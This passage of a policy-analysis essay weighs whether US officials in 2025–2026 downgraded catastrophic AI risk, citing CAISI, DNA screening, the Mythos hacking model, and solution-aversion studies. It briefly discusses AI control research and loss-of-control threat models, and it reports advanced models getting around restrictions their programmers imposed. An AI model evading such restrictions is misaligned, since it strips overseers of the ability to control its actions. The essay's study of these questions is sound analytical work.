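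The dropped safeguards would all have bound AI companies. Officials dropped Biden's reporting duty but kept CAISI's voluntary tests, which companies could refuse, even though both addressed weapons and cyberattacks. The choice therefore seems to reflect a judgment about the burden on companies rather than about which dangers matter, which fits the lowered-priority account. But officials who had lowered their estimate of the risk would also give up the more burdensome safeguard first, so the choice doesn't rule out the lowered-estimate account.

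### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Lutnick had already announced, on 3 June, that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, the office that was to do the testing. In that announcement, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards."

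Despite those statements, he kept the office open and gave it a list of jobs, several of which could have come from the old institute. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It would also compare American models with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in foreign systems. Another job, clearly different in spirit from the old institute's work, was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

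In an opinion piece published by Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, Carvao (2025) called Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he rejected limits on innovators while promising to keep AI systems up to national security standards. These positions are mostly compatible if Lutnick objected to compulsion rather than to testing. His word "guise", like Vance's suspicion of incumbents, concerns motives, so Lutnick could believe both that AI might help someone make a nerve agent and that Biden's staff had exploited such fears to control speech.

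In a second piece a month later, Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a sign that national priorities had shifted from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. These judgments are compatible because Carvao was describing the reasons officials now gave for the work, while MacKenzie was describing the work itself. An official's estimate of the risk could have risen, fallen or stayed the same under either description.

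The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the name. A tester can demonstrate that a model gives useful advice about a chemical weapon. Demonstrating that a future model would escape its operators is much harder, so a focus on demonstrable risks makes loss of control a minor part of CAISI's work. Lutnick may have wanted that because he thought loss of control was fantasy, or he may have thought a small office should run the tests that people already knew how to do.

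### What happened to DNA screening

Officials can easily recommend a measure without giving it money or a deadline, so what they did afterwards is better evidence. DNA screening is the best case to follow because the plan's commitment on it was specific.

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA online, and skilled customers can join the pieces into genes or even the whole genome of a virus. Suppliers screen orders by comparing the requested sequences with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and by checking who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the federal rules to voluntary guidance in 2010, which Biden's AI order turned into a condition of research funding. OSTP, his science office, set out the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).

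The framework therefore began as part of the policy that Trump revoked. In March 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its comments on the plan, asked officials to "preserve and reaffirm" the framework (Hopkins, 2025). On 5 May Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that told agencies to revise or replace it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR). *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* calls the path after that order uncertain. When officials promised strong screening in July, the revised or replacement framework was due within weeks.

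The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes its requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with a system that NIST has verified. They must also check the customer, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

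The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. A machine must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorized it, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

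*National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, CITI Program's guide for research organizations, describes an old framework in which suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance. So officials eventually delivered the enforcement they had promised in the plan, which would be surprising if they had included the biosecurity section only to keep experts happy.

Trump's May 2025 order gave agencies about three months to finish the policy, and they took eighteen. The delay is some evidence that officials did not think an AI-assisted pandemic was both likely and near, though agencies miss deadlines for many reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs. By November 2026 officials had also dealt with Mythos and set up a task force on superintelligence. The finished policy is therefore better evidence of how worried they were in late 2026 than of how worried they were when they signed the plan.

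Privately funded laboratories and companies remain outside the policy. This is weak evidence that officials didn't care much about them, because the president can attach conditions to grants far more easily than he can regulate every seller of DNA. Trump's May 2025 order also asked for legislative proposals within 180 days to cover settings without federal funding, which ARI (2025) called a "welcome and necessary step." In June 2026, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Both chambers of Congress had bipartisan bills on the subject that November, and NTI was still urging members to merge them and pass the result.

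Specialists generally liked what officials had done but doubted that it was enough. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives the views of three. Drew Endy of Stanford thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT agreed that it would make misuse harder, but pointed out that a terrorist could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the benchtop machines already in use, which the policy doesn't cover, and about ways of altering DNA that don't involve ordering it.

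The short-fragment problem has been getting worse. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) write for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio that new assembly techniques have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. They add that AI agents may defeat many current screening methods unless suppliers update them, but they still call the policy "a big step." In the simple model, their doubts are about e, the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, and are not evidence of what officials thought about p.

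Funding is the weakest part. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screeners, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding." According to 王, the government gave NIST this work without enough money, and Endy was unsure whether the money would arrive. If it doesn't, officials will have imposed a duty on universities and suppliers while declining to fund their own share.

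### What happened to CAISI

Officials gave CAISI a role in 16 of the plan's recommendations. Besides leading the tests of frontier models, it was to help design secure data centers, advise on incident response, hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year and check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points.

CAISI did some of this work quickly, publishing an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The evaluation reported that they lagged behind American models and were easier to trick into following malicious instructions. This was real security testing, but it was also good publicity for American companies, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether officials valued CAISI for safety or for competition.

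By November 2026 the office was tiny, had no permanent leader and no longer published its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If officials had considered these tests an important defense against mass death, it is hard to see why they would have left the office so small for more than a year after assigning it so much work. Either a low estimate of the risk or a low priority could explain this.

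ABC News also said that CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. Senior officials may have started to care about the results and wanted them sooner. They may also have wanted to control what CAISI released. The end of publication is just as ambiguous. A detailed account of how a model helps hackers might be dangerous to publish, but outsiders now have much less evidence of what CAISI is doing.

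In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorize funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress usually has to provide the money through separate legislation.

### Other reasons for keeping the measures

Nearly every safety measure in the plan had some other attraction, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer officials' beliefs from it. If a measure's other benefits were enough to justify it, officials could have kept it however small they thought the risk was.

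Officials could support these measures to help the US compete. Tests of frontier models show the government what China may soon be able to do, and research on control and interpretability could make AI more useful to the military. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that mandatory DNA screening would help American firms too, because companies that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. Officials who believed that would think screening had almost no net cost, or even a net benefit, and could support it even if they weren't worried about viruses.

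The measures also had political support. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum behind screening to security concerns in both parties, industry support for legal requirements and a number of biosecurity incidents. Companies that already screen their orders have a reason to want the same rule for competitors that don't. MacKenzie likewise attributed CAISI's survival to support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. An official with no view about the danger might still keep a measure with such wide support and little opposition.

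Much of the plan's safety content was also inherited from earlier proposals. A bipartisan House task force had already made 89 recommendations on AI, and the House Science Committee noted that many of them, including more work on evaluations, matched the plan. Staff who had to produce more than 90 policy actions in six months would naturally reuse existing ideas.

The biosecurity measures are harder to interpret because officials may have been worried about pathogens for reasons unrelated to AI. Trump's May 2025 order was largely about risky experiments on viruses, which had concerned many Republicans since the COVID-19 pandemic because they suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Someone who fears laboratory accidents and foreign bioweapons programs has good reason to want DNA screening, even if they think chatbots add nothing to the danger.

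These explanations weaken the argument from retained measures but don't refute it. Officials also wrote that AI could help malicious people make pathogens and that frontier models might soon pose new security risks. If they had thought these risks were practically zero, they could have justified the same measures by citing China, the military and laboratory accidents, as they did elsewhere. They then made DNA screening stricter than it had been under Biden, which gave universities another compliance burden they had not asked for. It is hard to believe that everyone involved privately considered an AI-assisted biological attack impossible.

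That is a fairly weak conclusion, though, because it fits an estimate of 0.3% as well as one of 5%. The text also doesn't show whether any of the signers had previously given a higher estimate.

### Is loss of control in the plan?

The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the plan. In the section on frontier models, officials kept weapons and cyberattacks from the definition of such models in Biden's order, but they replaced the evasion of human control through deception with "novel security vulnerabilities." They cited Biden's order elsewhere in the plan, so they probably knew what they were leaving out.

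In the AI Action Plan, officials asked CAISI to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior," but only in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is a weakness that somebody has planted on purpose, so the threat there is still a hostile person. Officials did not ask anyone to test whether an American model might deceive its developers or resist being shut down.

The research on "AI control systems" comes closest to addressing loss of control. AI safety researchers often use "control" for methods that prevent a model from doing damage even if it is trying to, such as having a second model check its actions. If the AI Action Plan uses the word in this sense, it includes one of the main lines of research on loss of control without naming that risk. But the plan doesn't define the term, and a general could just as easily take it to mean software that follows commands.

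The plan leaves out loss of control, as the narrowed-risk account predicts, but officials could have had other reasons for omitting it. They may have thought nobody yet knew how to test for it. Or they may have avoided the subject because they associated it with the "doomers" whom Sacks was about to attack, and preferred to fund the research under a military-sounding heading.

Suppose that officials who dismissed loss of control would leave it out of such a plan 95% of the time, and that officials who took it seriously would still leave it out 40% of the time for one of these reasons. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, so someone who began with even odds should be about 70% confident that officials had dismissed the risk. If political awkwardness would lead worried officials to leave it out 80% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.2 and the confidence to about 54%, barely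 above the initial 50%.

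## What did the policy turn of 2026 reveal about the views of 2025?

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed an AI model that was unusually good at breaking into software, and within two months Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. Most of the officials who had dropped safeguards in 2025 still had some influence over policy, so their reaction is a rough test of what they had believed. They moved quickly on cyberattacks but relied almost entirely on voluntary cooperation from AI companies, and in September Vance said that AI would not take over. This fits the narrowed-risk account best. But the reaction came after a shock that would have influenced almost anyone, so it is weaker evidence of what officials had thought a year earlier.

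The new model should have surprised officials who had thought the risk was low and made them willing to accept burdensome safeguards. Officials with other priorities should have been less surprised and should have looked for the least burdensome safeguards.

### What Mythos could do

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker make it do something its owner never intended, such as reveal passwords. To use one, the attacker must work out a method of attack, called an exploit. Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find highly complicated vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them, which greatly reduced the time hackers would need. By early June it had found thousands of vulnerabilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

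Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and let roughly 50 companies use it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the White House objected on security grounds when the company proposed raising that number to 120. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Officials also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve both the additional companies and the government, which Anthropic denied. So officials had a reason to limit access even if they thought other users would do no harm with the model.

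Mythos was evidence about cyberattack only. It didn't show that AI could help someone design a virus or that it would resist its operators. In the simple model, Mythos affected e, the share of the risk that a safeguard removes, as well as the probability p. An AI that finds a flaw for a hacker can find the same flaw for the people who maintain the software, so giving defenders early access became much more useful. An official might have become keener on early access without changing their estimate of the danger.

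### A month of arguments

On 5 May, about a month after Vance and Bessent had questioned AI executives by phone, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House was also considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them.

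CAISI, the office responsible for the tests, published a page about the agreements and took it down within days. Axios's *AI executive action stalled by infighting* cites a source who said the staff was told to remove the page but not why. The White House and the Commerce Department declined to say on the record whether the program was continuing.

Hassett suggested that future models might go through a process like drug approval, which was soon nicknamed an "FDA for AI." That idea did not last long either. Wiles and Sacks played it down, and Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted a "giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs." Sacks told Fox Business that the "real issue is not what the American labs do." He thought Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, so the country needed to strengthen its defenses now.

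By 21 May Trump had an order ready to sign, and the White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch. He called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of them were already on their way to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the leaked draft as mostly a plan for the government to protect its own systems. Under the draft, companies could also have chosen to let the government examine a powerful model for up to 90 days before release.

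Sacks, who no longer had a full-time White House post, called Trump that morning and reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), though PYMNTS notes that Musk publicly denied pressing him to shelve the order. OpenAI had supported the order. Semafor reported that the lobbying worked because it appealed to officials who wanted AI to advance quickly, including some on Hassett's National Economic Council and on Vance's staff.

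Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he hadn't wanted "to get in the way of that lead." He could have had this concern about the lead with almost any level of fear about AI. But a source told Axios that the order was "unnecessary" and "just something doomers wanted," which comes closer to saying there was little to fear. The source also said that Trump "just hates regulation." Trump may have had all of these reasons, or may have left it to Sacks to judge the danger.

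### What Trump signed in June

Trump signed a revised version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models," based only on their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the draft. Like the draft, the order rules out reading this part as authority for mandatory licensing.

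Federal agencies had no such choice and were given 30 days to start strengthening their own computer systems and to set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. Trump also told them to make defensive tools easier to obtain for "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities." These are almost the same targets Vance had warned executives about in April, so his concerns, or the briefing behind them, apparently had some influence on the text.

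The order may be less mild than it looks. The 30-day period comes before a developer releases a model to "trusted partners," whom the government helps choose, not before its public release. An article in Just Security points out that these partners might have privileged access indefinitely. If companies cooperated, officials could have a say for much longer than a month in who uses the most powerful models. That could appeal equally to an official who feared hackers and to one who wanted influence over a valuable industry.

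Trump gave CAISI no role in the order. He chose the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, to lead the work. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* quoted Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, who said people would ask whether CAISI's role was "being reduced or simply redefined." Axios had already described a struggle over whether the Commerce Department or the security agencies should handle testing, and the security agencies seem to have won.

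Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. (Klare dates it 6 June, but the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gives 5 June.) Klare considers it part of a more cautious approach because it requires rigorous testing, but Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from careful governance to fast adoption.

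The text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) supports the second interpretation more than the first. In it, Trump complained that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay." But he also required military AI to be "steerable, and controllable," and made research on those qualities a priority. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action, which is roughly the opposite of loss of control.

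The military had reason enough to want this whether or not anyone feared an AI takeover, as with the control research in the AI Action Plan. Much of the memorandum concerns companies' control over the AI that the military uses. Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no supplier could disable or alter an AI system the military relied on without the government's knowledge and approval. Someone mainly worried about AI misbehaving might have wanted the developer to remain able to shut the system down.

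### The models that went offline

On 12 June the Commerce Department took a step far harsher than anything in the order, using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported. The department ended the ban on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

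The government did not publish the directive. Anthropic said the directive cited "national security authorities," according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

For 18 days, officials kept a leading American company's best products off the market, in the middle of a race they said they had to win. This is the best evidence from 2026 that they would sometimes sacrifice a lot for security. But the ban was aimed at foreigners, even though an American criminal can misuse a hacking tool just as well. That suggests officials were thinking about China and other adversaries, unless they chose export controls only because that law was already available.

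Officials then returned to voluntary measures. On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the testing framework Trump had asked for in June, but did not reveal its contents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and suggested changes. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a letter in which five Democratic senators complained of "constantly changing dictates from the White House." They asked which standards officials used to judge a model dangerous. A published answer would also have helped show what officials believed.

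### What officials said from September

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published a long essay arguing that the industry had to slow down, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote that "we could lose control of the future to AI." *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports how Trump and Vance responded.

Trump wrote that the only control AI needed "is a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He added that his administration had stopped AI people from doing bad or potentially bad things, and named Amodei as an example. He was arguing that he could deal with the danger himself, not that AI was harmless. In the simple model, this is an argument about e, since it implies that rules would add little to what a good president already does.

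Vance told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies begging for regulation, which seemed to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse." He had made much the same accusation in 2024 and again in Paris. He admitted any technology has risks, but said he didn't think Americans should be scared of anything.

Vance's other remarks that month were gloomier. *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he described "really weird spiritual dark energy" on a Christian podcast, referring to some AI practices, including a burial ceremony for a retired model. In the spring, he had also told Air Force Academy graduates that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. On 18 September, CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) reported that he had warned of a "Frankenstein," a comparison that usually suggests an invention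 its maker can't control.

After Trump's meeting with AI executives on 29 September, Vance gave the clearest estimate any senior official had offered. He said many Americans associate AI with Skynet, and imagine machines seizing nuclear weapons and robots killing people. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) quotes him as adding, "And that's just not gonna happen." He called hacking "the most obvious negative use case" of frontier models so far.

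Vance wanted to rely on competition and existing product liability law, and to add regulation only if those failed. Liability law makes a company pay after its product has hurt someone. It works reasonably well when the company can afford the damages and the victims are alive to claim them. Someone who expected AI to kill millions would probably want safeguards that acted before the harm, so Vance's preference also suggests that he thought the risk of catastrophe was low.

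Vance made his most recent major remarks on AI at Samford University on 1 December. Zimmermann (2026), in *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*, reports that he presented such bias as a threat to free speech. *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, from the news aggregator Semblen, reports that he also warned that AI could "turn us into wage slaves in our own country." *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026), from the Russian agency RIA Novosti, adds that he said humans should control robots and not the other way round. He seems to have meant that as a point about whose interests regulation serves. The dangers he stressed at Samford were censorship and inequality, neither of which is catastrophic risk as defined here.

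Two days later the Super Intelligence Force and the companies set their deadlines for hiring outside auditors. Outside auditing is a broader safeguard than a test for hacking ability, but it is still part of a voluntary accord.

### How Sacks's forecasts fared

In August 2025 Sacks gave reasons for thinking the doomers were wrong, and those reasons can be checked against later events. His view of competition held up well. Anthropic seemed to be far ahead when it revealed Mythos, but by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model's abilities, according to Axios. That does not look like one company leaving all its rivals behind. Sacks was also right that cheap open models would be attractive. Gioino reports that DoorDash planned to use Chinese open-weight models for routine analysis while keeping sensitive work with an American provider.

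Sacks was right about the market in 2025, but the competition that reassured him then became part of the problem in 2026, because companies that match each other's models also match those models' dangerous abilities. Sacks made this argument himself in May, when he warned that Chinese models would soon be good at hacking.

He had also found it reassuring that models were specializing in areas such as coding, but this is less reassuring when a model that is very good at coding can also exploit flaws in software.

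Sacks's claim that models were "still at zero" in setting their own goals is harder to judge. Among the developments that made the administration reconsider, Klare lists rogue behavior, in which advanced models got around restrictions their programmers had imposed. Such cases weaken the reassurance Sacks drew from his claim, but they don't refute it, since the models may have been pursuing goals that people gave them.

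Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI also looks awkward in hindsight. A year later, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "SI," for super intelligence, in place of "AI" (Molloy, 2026, *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*). The new name may only be branding, though, since Vance used it in the same remarks in which he ruled out a takeover.

### Had officials thought the danger was small?

Platformer argues that officials sneered at safety until Mythos frightened them, and then revived an idea of Biden's that they had mocked. It quotes Sacks's attacks on doomers and Kratsios's complaint that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear."

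Competition with China supports this interpretation. China was no further behind in May 2026 than when Trump revoked Biden's order, and Axios reported that the White House still saw beating it as an "existential priority." If officials wanted some safeguards back even though the drawbacks had not shrunk, they must have expected the safeguards to do more good than before. The obvious explanation is that they now thought an attack more likely.

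Officials also behaved as if Mythos had surprised them. Axios described leaders across the government as "spooked," and the administration spent May arguing in public about a process it could have designed in 2025. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which largely barred it from federal contracts. By May the White House was writing guidance to help agencies get around that decision. If officials had expected an American company to build such a powerful hacking tool within months, they would have had good reason to stay on better terms with the company.

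This argument works better for some officials than for others. Vance had said in May 2025 that cybersecurity might collapse very soon, so Mythos confirmed his forecast. The AI Action Plan had also warned of new security risks "in the near future." And even for officials who were plainly surprised, such as those who had called the fears overblown, surprise shows only that their estimate was low before April 2026, not that it had fallen. (The columnist who wrote the Platformer article also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which had an interest in officials taking its warnings seriously.)

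### Why did they settle for voluntary measures?

If officials had learned that the danger was much greater than they thought, they asked oddly little of the companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that voluntary measures are the most this administration will accept, not a first step toward something stronger. The two thought the draft was about as modest as a serious response could be, yet Trump called off the signing and later cut the review period by two-thirds. He attributed the delay to the race with China. The memorandum he signed three days after the order was largely about adopting AI faster. This is what we would expect under the lowered-priority account, since the danger had grown but officials still wouldn't slow the industry down to deal with it.

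In September, the leaders of the biggest companies were asking for limits, so officials could no longer say that the whole industry objected to them. But a domestic slowdown would still have left China free to catch up. Vance and Trump rejected a slowdown, which makes sense if competition with China was their main reason for opposing limits.

However, officials with a wide range of risk estimates could choose the same weak safeguard. Suppose officials again value the loss from a catastrophe at $50 trillion and think each day of delay costs $1 billion. Suppose they also think a 30-day review would remove 6% of the risk and a 90-day review 8%. The 30-day review costs $30 billion, so it is worthwhile if they put the chance of catastrophe above 1%. The other 60 days cost $60 billion and remove only another 2% of the risk, so they are worthwhile only if the chance is above 6%. Officials who cut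 the review from 90 days to 30 could therefore put the chance anywhere between 1% and 6%.

The June export ban is the hardest fact to reconcile with fixed priorities, because it slowed an American company down. It may have been a brief panic, or it may show that officials accepted major drawbacks when they saw a specific threat but refused to create general rules for threats they hadn't seen yet.

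### Why only cyberattack?

The AI Action Plan had kept weapons and cyberattacks from Biden's definition of a dangerous model but dropped evasion of human control. Trump's June 2026 order kept only cyberattacks. It also left out CAISI, the office Lutnick had told to test for biological and chemical dangers. Vance's statements match this pattern. He called hacking a real problem and takeover a fantasy, in a year when models had begun to get around their restrictions. His statements are better evidence for the narrowed-risk account than anything from 2025, because the AI Action Plan had only omitted loss of control, while Vance explicitly rejected the most extreme version of it.

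The order's narrow scope has simpler explanations. Mythos was good at hacking, so the response was about hacking, and the agencies that led the work regularly deal with computer security. Officials also acted on biology, issuing the stricter DNA screening policy in November.

Vance's denial also doesn't rule out concern about loss of control. Skynet is the most extreme version, and someone can dismiss it while still worrying about a system that causes a disaster by ignoring its instructions. When Ross Douthat asked Vance in 2025 about AI getting out of control, Douthat told him to leave Skynet aside. The two answers therefore concern different scenarios and don't show that Vance's risk estimate fell between 2025 and 2026. But when Vance went on in September 2026 to describe what could happen instead, he mentioned careless developers whose products hurt people and didn't raise any less extreme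 way that AI might escape human control.

### Other pressures on officials

The public had turned against AI by 2026 for reasons that had little to do with catastrophe. The Information reports that people worried about jobs and electricity prices, and that hundreds of states, cities and counties had passed moratoriums on data centers. Trump's supporters were divided. Days before the cancelled signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged him to make testing mandatory. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) found that much of the MAGA movement favored regulation. So an official could have supported the June order just to look responsible.

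That motive doesn't explain the order's contents very well. A president trying to calm voters about their electricity bills would not normally choose a classified test of hacking ability and a secret framework. Public opinion better explains what officials said in the autumn, as midterm elections approached.

The Republicans lost those elections in a "historic defeat" that, according to PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026), put Vance's own future in doubt as he considered running for president in 2028. In September, Galbraith's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) had already called his half-skeptical tone an act. A candidate who needs both technology donors and voters who distrust technology has reason to sound worried about AI and opposed to regulating it, whatever he believes, so the Samford speech is poor evidence of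 how risky Vance thinks AI is.

Staff changes make it harder to say that "officials" changed their minds. Sacks's term as czar ended in March, just before Mythos, and the Treasury and the security agencies then took over much of the work. If Bessent had been in charge of AI policy in 2025, he might have wanted testing then too. Sacks still had enough influence in May to help stop an order by telephone, so the two groups were competing for Trump's support. Policy could change depending on which group had that support, without anyone revising a risk estimate.

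The conflict with Anthropic affects nearly every piece of evidence from 2026. It began in February, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. Officials who resented that refusal had a motive to ban Anthropic's models in June whether or not they were dangerous, and to scoff in September when its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. At Samford, Vance singled out Claude again, this time for political bias. But resentment can't be the whole explanation, because officials also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and they had no comparable quarrel with that company.

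## Can a change of priorities change the estimate, and whose estimate counts?

In 2026 Trump's officials took seriously the danger whose remedy they found acceptable, which was hacking. Protecting against hackers put little burden on AI companies, whereas the remedy their executives proposed for loss of control was to slow down. Officials may have taken hacking more seriously because the evidence for it was better. But disliking a remedy may also lead officials to think the danger is less likely.

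The simple model, p × e × L > c, leaves out the possibility that a change of priorities changes the risk estimate. In the model, the cost an official assigns to a safeguard (c) can rise while the probability of catastrophe (p) stays the same. Asking what "officials" believed also assumes that a government has a single estimate.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Campbell and Kay's *Solution Aversion* (2014) tested whether people doubt a problem more when they dislike the proposed remedy. In its climate experiment, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about a remedy based on regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others about one that relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology. Among Republicans,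 22% expected at least that much warming when the remedy was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. Democrats answered the same way in both cases.

Liberals reacted similarly to a conservative remedy. In an experiment about violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control played down how common the crime was when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

These people could not have learned how fast the planet is warming from a carbon tax. If their answers were sincere, a priority such as keeping government small had changed their belief about the warming. They may instead have denied the warming to express their opinion of the tax.

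The experiments were also small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If 30 Republicans had read each version (an invented number), the gap of 33 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so the real gap could be anywhere from 10 to 56 points.

Other researchers adapted the design to COVID-19 in September 2020 and asked for something closer to a risk estimate. They showed 438 Americans a one-minute video that stressed either strict government policies or market competition, then asked how many Americans would die by the end of the year. Conservatives gave higher death tolls after the video about markets, while liberals' estimates barely changed. But political ideology made a difference only when people assumed that the public would follow health guidelines, and support for free markets made a difference only when they assumed it would not.

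In four experiments, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025, *Solution spillover*) paired issues that did not yet divide the parties with a liberal or conservative remedy, and people then split along party lines. Some denied that the problem was severe because they disliked the remedy, and others exaggerated it because they liked the remedy. The same could happen with AI, since someone who already wants tighter control of technology companies has a motive to overestimate the danger. Biden's order paired tests of dangerous models with measures against discrimination, which could have divided people in this way over a risk they had no strong views about.

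However, Kafka and her co-authors measured how concerning people found an issue together with how much priority they thought it deserved, so their results can't show which changed more.

A far larger experiment suggests that the original estimate of the effect was too high. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included Campbell and Kay, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and they worked about equally well on both parties. Solution aversion is a theory about why the parties react differently, so these results are a reason to expect an effect much smaller than 33 points.

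### How to recognize a motivated estimate

In the earlier example, officials who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% dropped a $60 billion testing rule once competition had raised its cost to $150 billion. Suppose they feel uncomfortable about giving up protection against a danger they take seriously, so they find optimistic arguments more and more convincing, and their estimate drifts down to 1% within a year. Then the race eases and the rule costs $60 billion again, but at the new estimate its benefit is only $50 billion, so they don't bring it back. Someone who saw only that last decision would correctly conclude that the officials had a low estimate, but wouldn't know that their priorities had changed first.

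But an official can dislike a remedy and still judge the danger correctly. In the climate experiment, 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast even when the proposed remedy was regulation, and 45% rejected it even when the remedy was the free market. If the remedy pushed people in only one direction, it changed the answers of about a third of Republicans. Vance distrusted AI regulation but still worried about cybersecurity, and officials who complained about burdensome rules still tightened DNA screening.

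A low estimate can also make people dislike a remedy, because they resent measures to prevent something they don't expect. Campbell and Kay could separate cause from effect because they decided which remedy each person read about. Nobody can do that with officials who have been arguing about AI regulation for years.

The best evidence of motivated reasoning would be an estimate that changed when the proposed remedy changed but the facts didn't. For example, an official might put the chance of loss of control at 0.1% in a meeting about licensing AI companies and at 2% the same week in a meeting about research grants. But the official might only be tailoring the number to the audience, so private notes would be more convincing than meeting minutes.

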